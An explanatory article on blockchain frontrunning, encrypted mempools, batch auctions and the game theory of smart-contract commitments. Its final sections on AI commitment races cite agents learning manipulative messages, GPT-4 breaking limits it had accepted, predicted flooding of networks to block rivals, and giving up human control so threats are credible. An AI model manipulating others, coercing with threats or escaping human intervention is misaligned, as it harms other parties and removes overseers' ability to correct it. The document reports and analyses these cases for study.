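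In LUCID, senders bid for position with a fee that doubles as a deposit. They get back 127/128 of it if they reveal their trade and lose all of it otherwise. A $128 fee therefore costs an honest sender $1. Someone who reveals half the time pays $64.50 on average, so their revealed trades must earn $129 each to break even. An honest user willing to pay $1 for a position can therefore outbid most people who plan to withhold, but has to put up $128 briefly.

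A bot can also use the option to withhold against another user. If it suspects that a hidden order is a large purchase of a token, it can buy a place ahead of that order for its own purchase, wait for the user's key, and reveal its purchase only if it guessed right. With four places ahead of the user, it can choose among up to eight prepared plans by revealing only some of its transactions. LUCID lets users limit how many hidden transactions may run before theirs, but a strict limit can leave a transaction without a place.

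*A Criticism of LUCID and Encryption-Scheme-Agnostic Encrypted Mempool Designs* argues that these measures make such attacks more expensive without preventing them. A user can't easily tell how large a fee is needed, because that depends on how well the attacker can guess the hidden order.

The same post describes a new race at the reveal deadline. Arbitrageurs who trade against centralised exchanges would want to see the latest prices before deciding whether to reveal, so they would release their keys as late as possible. If the committee then splits almost evenly over whether a key was on time, the next builder may be able to choose whether to include the transaction. Late decisions have the benefit of bringing newer prices onto the ledger.

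### Sharing the key among several holders

Threshold encryption prevents a sender from submitting a hidden transaction and then refusing to reveal it. The sender encrypts the transaction with a public key, and each member of a group holds one share of the matching secret key. No member can decrypt the transaction alone, but a large enough subset can do so without the sender's cooperation.

Gnosis Chain, a smaller network built much like Ethereum, uses a threshold system called Shutter. According to Gnosis Chain, a smart contract fixes the order of the encrypted transactions before decryption. The key holders then produce a decryption key, and the validator puts the decrypted transactions in that order at the front of the block. Ordinary transactions can only come after them.

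According to brainbot (2026), the company that develops Shutter, the Gnosis Chain group had seven key holders in July 2026, six of them active. Any four together can decrypt transactions. If four colluded, they could read every pending encrypted transaction and trade ahead of it or sell the information. They could decrypt on their own computers without leaving a trace on the ledger, so a deposit would be a weak deterrent. If four were offline, nobody could decrypt anything.

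*An Anti-Collusion Mechanism for Threshold Encrypted Mempools* proposes a partial remedy in which key holders would be unable to decrypt a transaction until the block's proposer had signed a promise to include it at the top of the block. A proposer who broke the promise would lose a deposit.

Encryption also leaves a lot visible. Aptos, a public blockchain, has its own encrypted mempool, but observers may still see a pending transaction's sender, gas settings, expiry time and signatures, according to Aptos' *Encrypted Pending Transactions*. If an account has bought the same token every day for a month, a bot can guess what its next encrypted transaction will do. LUCID lets a different account pay for the ticket, but the user has to fund that account without linking the two.

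A transaction can also be decrypted without running. zkSecurity's *Encrypted Mempools* describes how a malicious proposer could fill a block with transactions that need a lot of computation and put its target near the end. The validators would decrypt the target, but the block would run out of capacity before the target could run. If the transaction could still enter a later block, bots could frontrun it like any other. zkSecurity, which sells audits of such systems, recommends that a decrypted transaction either run or fail permanently.

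| | Gnosis Chain | Aptos | Ethereum (LUCID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can decrypt | any 4 of 7 key holders | the validators jointly | the sender or a chosen delegate |
| Status in 2026 | running, seeking more validators | live on the main network | proposal only |
| Delay | most keys arrive after 1 to 3 seconds | 27 milliseconds in tests | until the next block |

The Gnosis Chain figure comes from the developers' own measurements in *Shutterized Optimism* and covers only the time needed to produce a key. An encrypted transaction first has to wait for a validator that runs the Shutter software. If one validator in twenty ran it and a block came every five seconds, the average wait would be 100 seconds. In April 2026, brainbot was still trying to win over the wider validator community.

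*Shutterized Optimism* also estimates that a key would fail to arrive within two seconds about once in 100,000 attempts. This assumes that key holders fail independently, but they run the same software. In April, brainbot reported fixing faults in that software that had affected several key holders in a related service.

*TrX* (Fernando, Policharla and colleagues, 2025) reports that encryption on Aptos increased the time from proposing a block to running it by 14 per cent. Encryption also costs the sender more. In an example from Aptos, a simple transfer costs 0.00015 APT, the network's currency, when unencrypted and 0.00105 APT when encrypted. This sevenfold increase matters little to someone protecting a large trade, but it could discourage people from encrypting every transaction.

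Shutter and Aptos show that encryption works on live networks, but none of these figures measures whether it has reduced frontrunning. The claim that it leaves users better off still rests on theory.

### Why Ethereum has not adopted encryption

In early 2026, Ethereum had two competing proposals for hiding orders. brainbot had published EIP-8105 in December 2025, and the LUCID team published its proposal in February. The two groups then worked together, and brainbot backed LUCID as a main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade planned after Glamsterdam. Developers rejected LUCID for that role in March, according to EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Consensus (ACDE) Call #232*.

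In *H is for hardness*, developers opposed making LUCID a main feature, arguing that it was too new, that few encrypted mempools operated at scale, and that all the ones they knew of leaked information such as gas limits. They were willing to reconsider it for a later upgrade after more testing. Neither proposal is among the 62 candidates graded in the Ethereum Foundation's *The Hegotá EIP Opinion Post and Tier List* (2026). The *Hegotá* page on Ethereum's website gives the second quarter of 2027 as a provisional date for the Hegotá upgrade, so an encrypted mempool built into Ethereum is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

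The designs are still changing. Thiery's *Encrypted frame transactions* proposes running decrypted transactions in the same twelve-second turn in which the builder commits to them, which would shorten LUCID's delay. By July, brainbot, the Ethereum Foundation and others were re-evaluating three designs, two of which would build threshold encryption into the protocol. According to the criticism of LUCID, threshold encryption is the better solution in principle, but no existing scheme is secure and efficient enough for Ethereum.

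Ethereum users could also encrypt their transactions without a change to Ethereum's rules. *Threshold Encrypted Mempools with mev-commit Preconfirmations* describes a system in which builders promise to include encrypted transactions before they can read them, and lose a deposit if they break the promise. Shutter's key holders release the decryption keys only after enough builders have committed. In July, brainbot reported that progress was slow because its partner Primev was short of engineers.

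### Racing for what everyone can see

Encrypting transactions doesn't remove the race for opportunities that are already public. If the price of ETH rises on Binance, every arbitrageur can see that pools on Ethereum are now selling it too cheaply. The first to trade still takes the profit, even if the arbitrageurs can't see each other's transactions. *SoK: Cross-Domain MEV* (2023) notes that the people who supply a pool's reserves still lose money to such trades if encryption is the only change.

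Encrypted ordering could make some problems worse. Wang and colleagues expect it to increase speculative transactions, but Elowsson and colleagues think LUCID would limit the increase because decrypted transactions normally get at most an eighth of a block.

Encrypting transactions may also leave prices wrong for longer. *Reveal, Correct, Then Pay* (2026) considers a network that fixes the order of a batch of encrypted transactions before decrypting and running them. If one of them pushes a price away from its proper level, nobody can add a correction designed for that move to the same batch, because the order is already final when the transactions become readable. This problem remains even if decryption is faster, and it matters most for contracts whose payouts depend on the price at a given moment. The paper proposes leaving time for corrections before calculating those payouts.

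Passerat-Palmbach (2026), in *SoK: Encrypted Mempools Through the MEV Lens*, adds that current designs rule out auctions for the right to trade after a user, because bidders cannot read the user's trade. Such auctions can pass part of the proceeds to the user. Passerat-Palmbach works for Flashbots, which develops them, but the argument holds for any design that fixes the order of all transactions before decrypting any of them.

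### One price for everyone in the batch

Batch auctions deal with public opportunities by changing how trades are priced. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed them for stock markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They studied price gaps between two investments that track the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and one in New York. Firms spent heavily on speed, and the typical duration of a gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per gap barely changed.

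They proposed that an exchange collect orders for a short interval, keep them hidden until the interval ends, and then fill them all at the single price where supply meets demand. In the earlier example, a share is on offer at 100 pence when news makes it worth 101. Two traders want to buy it, and the fast trader's order arrives 0.1 milliseconds before the slow trader's.

If the exchange handles orders one at a time, the fast trader always buys at 100 pence and gains a penny. If it instead runs an auction every 100 milliseconds, the two orders nearly always fall into the same batch, so arriving first doesn't help. If the slow trader bids 100.9 pence, the fast trader has to bid more to win, and the price will be between 100.9 and 101 pence. The winner gains at most a tenth of a penny, and the seller gets the rest.

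The fast trader's lead matters only if the batch closes between the two arrivals, which happens about one time in a thousand (0.1 divided by 100). Batching therefore reduces the lead's value from a penny per opportunity to about a thousandth of a penny. The seller also has until the end of the interval to cancel the outdated offer.

Arbitrum's bidding rounds reduce the value of speed in the same way, but traders bid for a place in line. The winner still buys at the old price, and the bid goes to the network. In a batch auction, traders compete on the price of the share itself, so the person on the other side of the trade benefits.

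An Ethereum block collects twelve seconds of transactions, but it isn't a batch auction in this sense either, because its trades don't share a single price.

### Batch trading on Ethereum

CoW Protocol is a trading service that runs a form of batch auction on Ethereum. A user signs an order stating what to sell and the least they will accept, rather than sending a trade to an exchange. Competing firms called solvers look for ways to fill the current orders by matching them with each other, using exchange pools, or trading from their own stock. The winning solver settles its batch in one transaction.

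If one user sells 1 ETH for dollars while another buys 1 ETH, a solver can match them directly, without using a pool, at a price between the pool's buying and selling prices. Neither trade moves the pool's price, so bots have nothing to sandwich and no price gap to exploit.

CoW has moved away from the auction that Budish and colleagues described. *Walraswap* (2023), a proposal for a rival exchange, reports that CoW no longer requires one price for all trades in a batch. CoW's solvers have aimed to maximise the total gain over users' minimum prices. A batch can leave out orders that a market-clearing price would have filled. Users depend more on competition between solvers and on their own minimum price than on equal treatment within the batch.

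Batching also helps less when few orders share a batch. *RediSwap* (2024) points out that an order alone in its batch has no counterpart to trade with. It estimates that solvers filled 12.5 to 17.7 per cent of CoW orders by trading with users one at a time, without using a pool or matching users with each other.

That estimate shows how solvers filled orders, not whether users got better prices. Measuring the price benefit would require comparing each trade with the price the same order would have gotten elsewhere at that moment, after fees. CoW also can't end racing by itself. When a solver uses an outside pool, its trade still has to enter an Ethereum block, and every bot can compete for any price gap the trade leaves behind.

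### Can a network agree on who came first?

Another approach keeps arrival order but doesn't let any single operator decide it. Many computers, called nodes, each report the order in which they received the transactions, and the network combines the reports. In *Order-Fairness for Byzantine Consensus*, Kelkar, Zhang, Goldfeder and Juels (2020) started from the natural rule that one transaction should run before another if most nodes received it first.

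The rule can contradict itself. Suppose three nodes receive transactions X, Y and Z in different orders because messages travel by different routes.

| Node | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

Two of the three nodes received X before Y, two received Y before Z, and two received Z before X. Whichever transaction the network runs first, most nodes received some other transaction before it. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, and it can arise even if every node is honest.

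Kelkar and colleagues therefore weakened the rule. Transactions caught in a cycle go into the same group, and the network only guarantees that transaction X will not be in a later group than transaction Y if most nodes received X first. The network needs another rule to order transactions within each group. If that rule is a random draw, bots again have a reason to send duplicates.

Hedera, a public network, avoids cycles by giving each transaction the median of the times at which the network's nodes received it. The resulting order can differ from the order in which most nodes received the transactions. For example, three nodes might receive transaction A after 1, 5 and 6 milliseconds, respectively, and transaction B after 2, 3 and 7. The first and third nodes received A before B, but B runs first because its median is 3 and A's is 5.

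No large public blockchain seems to enforce the majority rule itself, so its effect on racing is known only in theory. Even a perfect version would reward speed. Suppose a user's order takes 100 milliseconds to reach most nodes, and a bot connected to the first node to receive it reads it after 10. If the bot's own order takes another 60 milliseconds to reach the other nodes, it arrives after 70, and the network correctly records that most nodes received the bot's order first. Encrypting orders would stop the bot from reading the user's order, but bots could still race for a price gap that everyone can see.

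## What happens when agents bind themselves with smart contracts?

Bots mostly use smart contracts to trade, but a contract can also restrict what its owner does later, and rivals can read the restriction before they act. It can therefore commit its owner to a course, as removing the steering wheel does in Chicken. Suppose the payoffs in Ann and Ben's game are in ETH, and Ann pays 10 ETH into a contract that returns the money if she holds course and destroys it if she swerves. If Ben holds course, a crash costs her 10 ETH and swerving costs her 11, so she will hold course whatever he does. Ben can check the code and the deposit, so he swerves, and Ann gets her deposit back and wins 1 ETH.

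The deposit has to be more than 9 ETH, because a crash is 9 ETH worse for Ann than yielding. With a smaller deposit, she would still rather yield than crash, so Ben could hold course and expect her to yield.

In Schelling's house-buying example, the seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet. A smart contract avoids this problem because nobody can change it after deployment, as Gudmundsson and Hougaard note in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025). But the contract needs data on whether Ann swerved. It can check anything on the ledger, such as a bid or a payment. For a game on a real road, somebody would have to report the result, and Ben could bribe that person.

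### Racing to lead

A Stackelberg leader is a player whose commitment is fixed and known before the others choose. The term comes from Heinrich von Stackelberg, who modelled a dominant firm of this kind in 1934. If Ann and Ben each try to deploy a contract, the one whose transaction runs first becomes the leader, so their race for block position is a commitment race in the strict sense. Unlike an arbitrage bot, Ann profits from going first only if Ben sees her move and gives way.

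The ledger can keep both sides of such a race from making incompatible commitments. Schelling's buyer and seller could sign incompatible offers because neither knew what the other had signed. Transactions on a blockchain run one after another, and each can check what earlier ones did. Ben can write his transaction so that it locks up his deposit only if Ann has not locked up hers. If he loses the race, his transaction reverts, and he pays a small fee but avoids a crash.

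Racing can still leave both Ann and Ben worse off. The leader gains 1 ETH and the follower loses 1, so the earlier place is worth 2 ETH to each. If they submit sealed bids for it and only the winner pays, both bid almost 2 ETH. The winner ends up with about 1 − 2 = −1 ETH, the same as the loser, and the validator receives almost 2 ETH. Two drivers who locked their steering blindly lost only 0.1 each on average, so avoiding crashes has made the contest more expensive for Ann and Ben. However, the validator gains the money they lose, while nobody gained from the crashes.

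*Rational Censorship Attack* (2025) analyses a similar race, in which several users each publish a contract inviting others to join an attack on a blockchain. The earliest contract wins, and a user who expects everyone else to form a coalition does better by not publishing a rival contract.

### A contract that responds to another contract

Suppose Ann's contract is already on the ledger and Ben deploys one that responds to it. In Chicken this doesn't help him, because Ann's deposit has settled what she will do and he can still only choose between −1 and −10. His response can influence Ann only if she learns of it before she commits. For example, if his contract already bound him to hold course whenever she locked up a deposit, she would lose 10 by locking one up, but Ben would then be the leader.

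Responding is more useful in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Ann defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without contracts, Ann and Ben both defect and get 1 each. If Ann simply binds herself to cooperate, Ben defects and she gets 0. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

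A conditional contract can lead both agents to cooperate. Suppose Ann deploys one that cooperates if Ben has bound himself to cooperate and defects otherwise. Ben gets 3 by binding himself and at most 1 by refusing, so he binds himself and both get 3. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to Schelling's 1956 essay.

But Ann's contract could also require Ben to pay her 1.9. That would leave him with 1.1, which is still better than 1, and give her 4.9. Cooperation raises their combined payoff from 2 to 6, and Ann takes 3.9 of the extra 4. If Ben had deployed first, he could have done the same to her. The leader cannot push the follower below what the follower can secure alone, which is 1 here and −1 in Chicken, but it can take nearly everything above that.

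Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose a way to remove the leader's advantage. Each player submits a deposit and a rule for responding to the others' actions. A coordinating contract collects the rules, finds a set of actions that fits them, carries it out and returns any unused money. If Ann and Ben both submit "do what the other does" in the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. Both players prefer cooperation, so Gudmundsson and Hougaard take it as the outcome in their model. The rule is also safe, since a player who matches a defector gets 1, the same as without contracts.

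Similar rules can discourage free riding in larger groups. Suppose three players can each put up to 10 ETH into a shared project, and each submits a rule to match the average of the other two contributions, rounded down. All three can contribute 10 under these rules. If one player insists on contributing nothing, the rules lower the other two players' contributions from 10 to 5, then 2, then 1 and finally 0, so the free rider gets nothing from them.

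Matching is riskier in Chicken. Two drivers who match each other can both swerve and get 0, but a driver who matches someone bound to hold course gets −10. Ann could exploit this by locking up her deposit before the coordinating contract collects any rules.

Matching also fails when players want to coordinate but disagree about how. If Ann prefers a concert, Ben prefers a film, and both would rather go together than alone, either event is consistent with matching rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard don't count this as an equilibrium, because the players disagree about which outcome the rules should produce. Whoever could commit beforehand would get to choose the event.

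### What contracts do to games in general

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) analyses contracts in any game with a finite number of moves. It represents a game as a tree, with a branch for each possible move. A player who deploys a contract cuts off some of their own future branches. The paper assumes that everyone can read every contract, that contracts bind absolutely, and that no player is indifferent between two outcomes.

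Giving one player a contract is provably equivalent to making that player the Stackelberg leader. When both players in a two-player game have contracts, the contract deployed first can depend on the one deployed second, as Ann's does in the prisoner's dilemma. The leader can then punish the follower for deploying the wrong contract. Game theorists call the result a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium.

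Their example is a pure threat. The follower can choose an outcome that costs it 1 and gives the leader 1, and the leader can choose an outcome that is infinitely bad for both. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, turn this into a story in which one player can hand over a coin or keep it, and the other can then start a nuclear war. The other player wouldn't start a war over a coin, so the owner keeps it. But if the other player first deploys a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, the owner hands it over.

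For such a threat to work, the contract has to check what the other player has deployed. Landis and Schwartzbach point out that the contract can demand an exact piece of code and check only whether the other player has deployed it. It then doesn't need to work out what an arbitrary program will do, which no program can do in general.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also argue that deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy a contract that restricts nothing. But players in their model know the possible moves and payoffs from the start, so they never face Kokotajlo's problem of having to commit in ignorance. A player who might learn something important later could prefer to wait, but would then risk becoming the follower.

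Finding the best contract can also be hard. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a method for finding it when there are two contracts and players see all earlier moves. Its running time grows with the number of positions in the game multiplied by the number of possible endings. They also prove that, with no limit on the number of contracts, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Players in a complicated game would probably have to settle for simple contracts.

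Not every game is vulnerable. Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding contracts, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They tested two published escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete. One was resilient, but in the other, a seller could use a contract to make the buyer falsely dispute delivery and lose a deposit.

### An attack on fee auctions

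Bidders could also use contracts against whoever sells block space. In *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) assume that bidders know what each place in a block is worth to the others, are indifferent to risk, and can make their bids depend on each other's contracts.

The paper's main example has three bidders and two places. Put in dollars, a place is worth $25 to one bidder, $50 to another and $75 to the third. In an ordinary auction, the $50 and $75 bidders each bid just over $25 and win. The $75 bidder can instead deploy a contract that bids two cents if both of the others bind themselves to bid one cent, and otherwise bids as before. If they comply, the $75 bidder is sure of a place and the other two draw lots for the remaining one. The table shows average profits, leaving out the cents.

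| | No contracts | $75 bidder leads | $25 bidder leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 bidder | $0 | $12.50 | $25 |
| $50 bidder | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| $75 bidder | $50 | $75 | $37.50 |
| Validator | $50 | almost $0 | almost $0 |

When the $75 bidder leads, it uses its contract to organise collusion and no bidder loses. When the $25 bidder leads, the result is closer to extortion. The $25 bidder uses its contract to threaten a bid of just over $50 for a place worth only $25 to it. That bid would leave the $50 bidder with nothing and force the $75 bidder to pay $50. Both do better by complying, although the $75 bidder would have been better off if nobody had contracts. The $50 bidder cannot lead an attack, because it can only threaten to bid what it would have bid anyway.

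The general theorem covers *n* bidders and *m* places. The leader can promise free places to some bidders, making a group of *k* including itself. Let *H* be the *k*th highest value and *L* the highest value among those who would lose an ordinary auction. If there is no base fee, the attack works whoever leads, provided that

*H*/*L* < (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − *m*).

With three bidders, two places and no promises to others, the condition is that the highest value is less than twice the lowest. In the example, the highest value is three times the lowest, so whether the attack works depends on who leads. Landis and Schwartzbach also show that if values are spread evenly over a range starting at zero, the condition almost always holds in large auctions with less than 53 per cent more bidders than places.

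They conclude that bidders gain as a group. In the example, when the $75 bidder leads, the bidders' combined profit rises from $75 to $112.50, but the validator loses $50, so the total falls from $125 to $112.50. The lottery reduces the total because it sometimes gives a place to the $25 bidder instead of the $50 bidder. If the $25 bidder leads, the total is $87.50.

The attack is also fragile. The $50 bidder prefers the lottery by only half a cent, so even a slight aversion to risk would make it refuse. Landis and Schwartzbach acknowledge that cautious bidders are harder to recruit. In their model, the validator also can't respond, but a real validator could leave out transactions that offer almost nothing.

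### Threats against customers and voters

Validators could use contracts too. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments*, compare upcoming validators to popsicle sellers along a one-way boardwalk. Suppose a popsicle is worth $1 to a customer at the first stall and loses 10 per cent of its value with each further stall. Without contracts, the first seller can charge only 10 cents, because at any higher price the customer would walk on to a second seller who gave popsicles away.

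The first seller now deploys a contract that gives popsicles away unless all the other sellers bind themselves to charge $1. Nobody can compete with free popsicles, so the others gain nothing by refusing. Once they comply, the customer has nowhere cheaper to go and pays the first seller $1.

The other sellers earn nothing whether they comply or not, so they have no reason to cooperate. Landis and Schwartzbach suggest that the leader could pay them a little, which would be expensive if there were many sellers. They think the attack isn't feasible today, partly because of limits on what contracts can compute, but worry that future blockchains may allow it.

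*Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (Sarenche, Tas et al., 2024) describes a threat closer to how Ethereum works now. Validators vote for the latest block, and a quarter of their voting reward depends on the next block including a correct vote. The validator due to propose the next block announces that it will include only votes for the block before the latest one. Voters who ignore this lose part of their reward. If enough voters comply, the attacker can replace the latest block and take its MEV.

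Sarenche and colleagues estimate that the attacker would gain 0.0711 ETH per replaced block, about €170 in October 2024, which would raise its block reward by 56 per cent. Voters could defeat the simplest version of the attack if they all refused together. The researchers propose that a later group of voters, instead of a single validator, should confirm which votes arrived on time.

*Stackelberg Attack on Protocol Fee Governance* (Hajjar, 2024) describes how the suppliers of an exchange's reserves could threaten its managers. A contract called the Grim Forker would commit the suppliers to moving to a copy of the exchange if the managers raised fees.

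None of these papers reports anyone using such a contract as a threat in practice. Technical limits may be part of the reason, but *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a victim has little reason to help verify a threat, whereas both sides of a deal want to check it. The post also predicts that simple automatic devices will suit destructive threats better than they suit complicated trade agreements. Even a simple contract cannot influence a bot that never reads it. The attack on fee auctions can tolerate some such bots, but only by treating them like the bidders it promises free places.

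### The intermediary between committed agents

Block producers can also profit from other people's commitments. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) treats every transaction as a commitment that becomes credible when it enters the ledger. The block producer sees the transaction beforehand and can test the effect of placing others around it. The paper describes MEV as a cost of relying on a self-interested intermediary. The Flashbots talk *Credible commitment devices, MEV, and coalition formation* goes further and calls MEV a necessary result of using commitment devices open to everyone.

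Sun and colleagues illustrate the problem with two drivers who follow a random traffic signal. Each driver's average payoff is 4.33 if the signal is honest, but a driver gets 7 when instructed to drive fast while the other is instructed to stop. A driver could therefore pay the signal's operator anything less than 2.67 for that outcome and still gain. The other driver would find this hard to detect, since an honest signal sometimes gives the same instruction.

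They also predict that AI agents using such devices would try to become the Stackelberg leader, if necessary by flooding the network to block rivals' commitments. The contract version of Chicken shows this incentive. If Ann's transaction is about to run first, Ben would pay up to 2 ETH to delay it until his own has run. He could spend the money on an attack or offer it to the block producer.

The evidence for this prediction comes from simulations. In one that Sun and colleagues cite, an agent learned to propose contracts that gave it nearly all the gains from cooperation. In another, agents learned to send manipulative messages. Neither simulation shows agents blocking a rival's commitment on a blockchain.

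The account of the intermediary has better support, because frontrunning and sandwich trades are on the public ledger. The April 2023 relay exploit, also cited as support, isn't an example of the predicted behaviour, because the validator did not stop a rival from committing.

### Revealing a secret on condition

Agents may also fail to reach a deal because revealing what they know would be dangerous. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study devices that reveal private information only to agents with suitable commitments. Their example is a dispute between two countries.

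Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would cost each side 0.2. Country B wins with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is therefore worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.1 to a weak one. Country A cannot tell which it faces. If A thinks B is probably weak, A does best to offer just over 0.1, and a strong B rejects the offer and fights.

B could let inspectors in to prove its strength, but they would also find a weak point in its defences. If an attack there would reduce B's payoff by 0.3, a strong B that accepted a share of 0.5 after the inspection could end up with only 0.2, so it would rather fight. A conditional device lets B reveal everything only if A has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to offer a strong B a share of, say, 0.6. A then keeps 0.4, instead of the 0.1 it would get from fighting a strong B.

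DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome in which every player expects at least as much as it would get if the others punished it. This includes every efficient outcome. The theorem requires that players can prove what they reveal, share a source of randomness, and submit their devices at the same time, so no player can commit first.

Programs that condition on each other can loop endlessly, as A's program checks B's, which checks A's, and so on. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes early solutions as brittle because they required both programs to have identical code. DiGiovanni and Clifton instead give each program a small probability *ε* of cooperating without checking further. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − *ε*)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game. If *ε* is 1 per cent, the gain is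 at most about 2 per cent of that payoff.

The theorem supports unfair outcomes as well as fair ones, and players still have to choose compatible targets. They can therefore still clash over rival definitions of fairness, as Kokotajlo described. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote that no AI system at the time was transparent enough to use their devices.

### Language models with contracts

Flashbots funded an early test of whether language models can use commitments. *FRP-38* gave Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a fixed set of contracts in three games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which players contribute to a common fund, and a harvest game in which players pick apples from a shared supply. The experimenters varied which models played together and whether the models had full or partial access to the contracts.

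Flashbots reports that contracts substantially increased the players' combined payoff. The models reached the best outcome for the group in the simpler games, but the effect varied in more complicated ones. Flashbots' summary omits the scores and the number of games played, so we cannot judge how large or reliable the improvement was. The models are also several generations old.

In the harvest game, GPT-4 sometimes proposed or accepted limits on picking nearby apples even when apples were plentiful. It then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. Flashbots interprets this as a tendency to favour the group, but GPT-4 may have failed to predict what it would do next. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 rejected contracts more often and rarely had this problem.

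Newer experiments let models write their own contracts. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate before they start moving or trading. The experimenters turn some agreements into code and enforce them automatically. Others stay in ordinary language, and a separate model, Qwen-3-235B, interprets them during the game. Researchers can then study whether vague wording causes enforcement to fail.

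In *CoopEval* (2026), each agent proposes a contract, the agents vote for every proposal they approve of, and ties are broken at random, so an agent gains nothing by proposing first. To test whether language models would race to commit, experimenters would have to make the earliest contract binding and see whether agents hurried to post one before they understood the game.

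## How far does this evidence apply to commitment races among AI agents?

Trading bots and the agents in Kokotajlo's argument both gain by moving early and sometimes act before they know enough. The two kinds of race differ in most other respects.

| | Races between trading bots | Commitment races between AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prize | usually a price gap | a concession from another agent |
| What "first" means | an earlier place on the ledger | others learn of the commitment before they choose |
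| Who settles the order | a validator, block builder or sequencer | nobody, unless the agents agree on a system |
| How long a commitment binds | usually seconds | possibly forever |
| What a loser loses | usually a fee | whatever it concedes, or far more if commitments clash |
| Threats | rare | often the point of the commitment |

The most important difference is how much a loser can lose. On Base, the fee for a failed attempt is typically less than a cent, but the losses from clashing commitments have no such limit. The two AI systems in *The Commitment Races problem* end up in all-out war, in which each could lose more than the thing they disagreed about was worth.

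A worse crash can make a race less harmful on average, though, because the racers commit less often. Suppose each driver in Chicken loses *C* in a crash, and neither sees the other's choice before deciding. In the equilibrium where both commit equally often, each commits with probability 1/*C* and loses 1/*C* on average. Raising the crash loss from 10 to 1,000 therefore lowers the average loss from 0.1 to 0.001.

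This works only if each driver knows roughly how often the other commits. If a crash means a loss of 1,000 for each driver and each still commits one time in ten, each loses 10 on average from crashes, which is ten thousand times as much as at the balance point. Bots can learn how often to commit by trial and error because each failure is cheap, but an agent that commits only once, over something very valuable, has no chance to practice.

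An AI agent's mistake may be impossible to undo. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an agent's commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. People who want others to believe their agent's threats therefore have a reason to give up control over it.

### Would the agent rather not know?

A comment on the LessWrong forum post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) proposes that commitment races occur only when information about other agents' commitments has negative value for everyone involved. Each agent then hurries to commit before it learns something that would make it back down.

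Information can hurt the agent that has it if a rival knows the agent will have it. If Ann secretly learns that Ben has thrown out his steering wheel, she benefits, because she can swerve and get −1 instead of −10. But if Ben knows that she will look, he can throw out his wheel and rely on her to swerve. If both drivers wore blindfolds and knew it, each would average −0.1, so Ben's knowing that she will look lowers Ann's average payoff by 0.9. A useful version of the test is therefore whether an agent would pay to convince its rivals that it can't see what they have committed to.

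The bots in Ethereum's gas auctions would not have benefited from that. They did better when they saw rival bids sooner, and they became faster over time. On Arbitrum, searchers opened thousands of connections to get the sequencer's updates early. By this test, neither contest was a commitment race.

Blind raising looks more like one, because the bot ignores its rival's bids. But it ignores them only because they arrive too late to be useful. If the bot could see them instantly and at no cost, it would use them.

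Senders of speculative transactions also don't know whether a profit exists or how many rivals are trying for it, and they would like to know both. If a price gap is worth $1 and an attempt costs one cent, a bot that knew 99 other attempts were already on their way would save its money. Acting in ignorance hurts these senders, as it would hurt agents in a commitment race, but they aren't avoiding knowledge of anyone's commitments.

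High opening bids are the hardest case because being able to see them could either hurt or help a rival. If the rival couldn't see the bid, a trader hoping to scare it off would have less reason to bid so high, and the rival might do better. But seeing the bid also helps the rival avoid a contest it would probably lose or regret winning. Which effect is larger depends on the trade.

The smart-contract version of Chicken clearly passes the test. Ann locks up her deposit because Ben will read the contract, so he would gain if she believed he couldn't read it. But the examples of such contracts come from theory, and most of the bot races in the large public record fail the test.

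### Can updateless agents avoid the race?

The commenter who proposed the test thought that updateless agents should not end up in commitment races. An updateless agent sticks to the policy that looked best given its beliefs before it learned anything about its situation (its prior).

The standard example is a bet on a fair coin. If it lands heads, a stranger asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the stranger pays the agent $1,000, but only if the stranger predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. After heads, paying only loses $100, so an agent that reconsiders will refuse, and a stranger who predicts this will pay it nothing after tails. An updateless agent pays after heads because it follows the policy that was best before the toss.

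The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended this approach in the discussion of Soto's post. He argued that updateless agents don't need to avoid information, because they respond to it as their earlier selves would have wanted. For example, learning that Ben has thrown out his wheel doesn't force Ann to swerve if her policy is not to.

Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but they must decide in advance which information may affect their actions. A policy that responds to other agents can avoid some crashes, but those agents can also exploit it. Which policy looks better depends on the agent's prior. If Ann and Ben both start out believing that most drivers swerve when they see that the other driver has no steering wheel, each may decide to always hold course. They can then crash even if each reads the other's policy perfectly.

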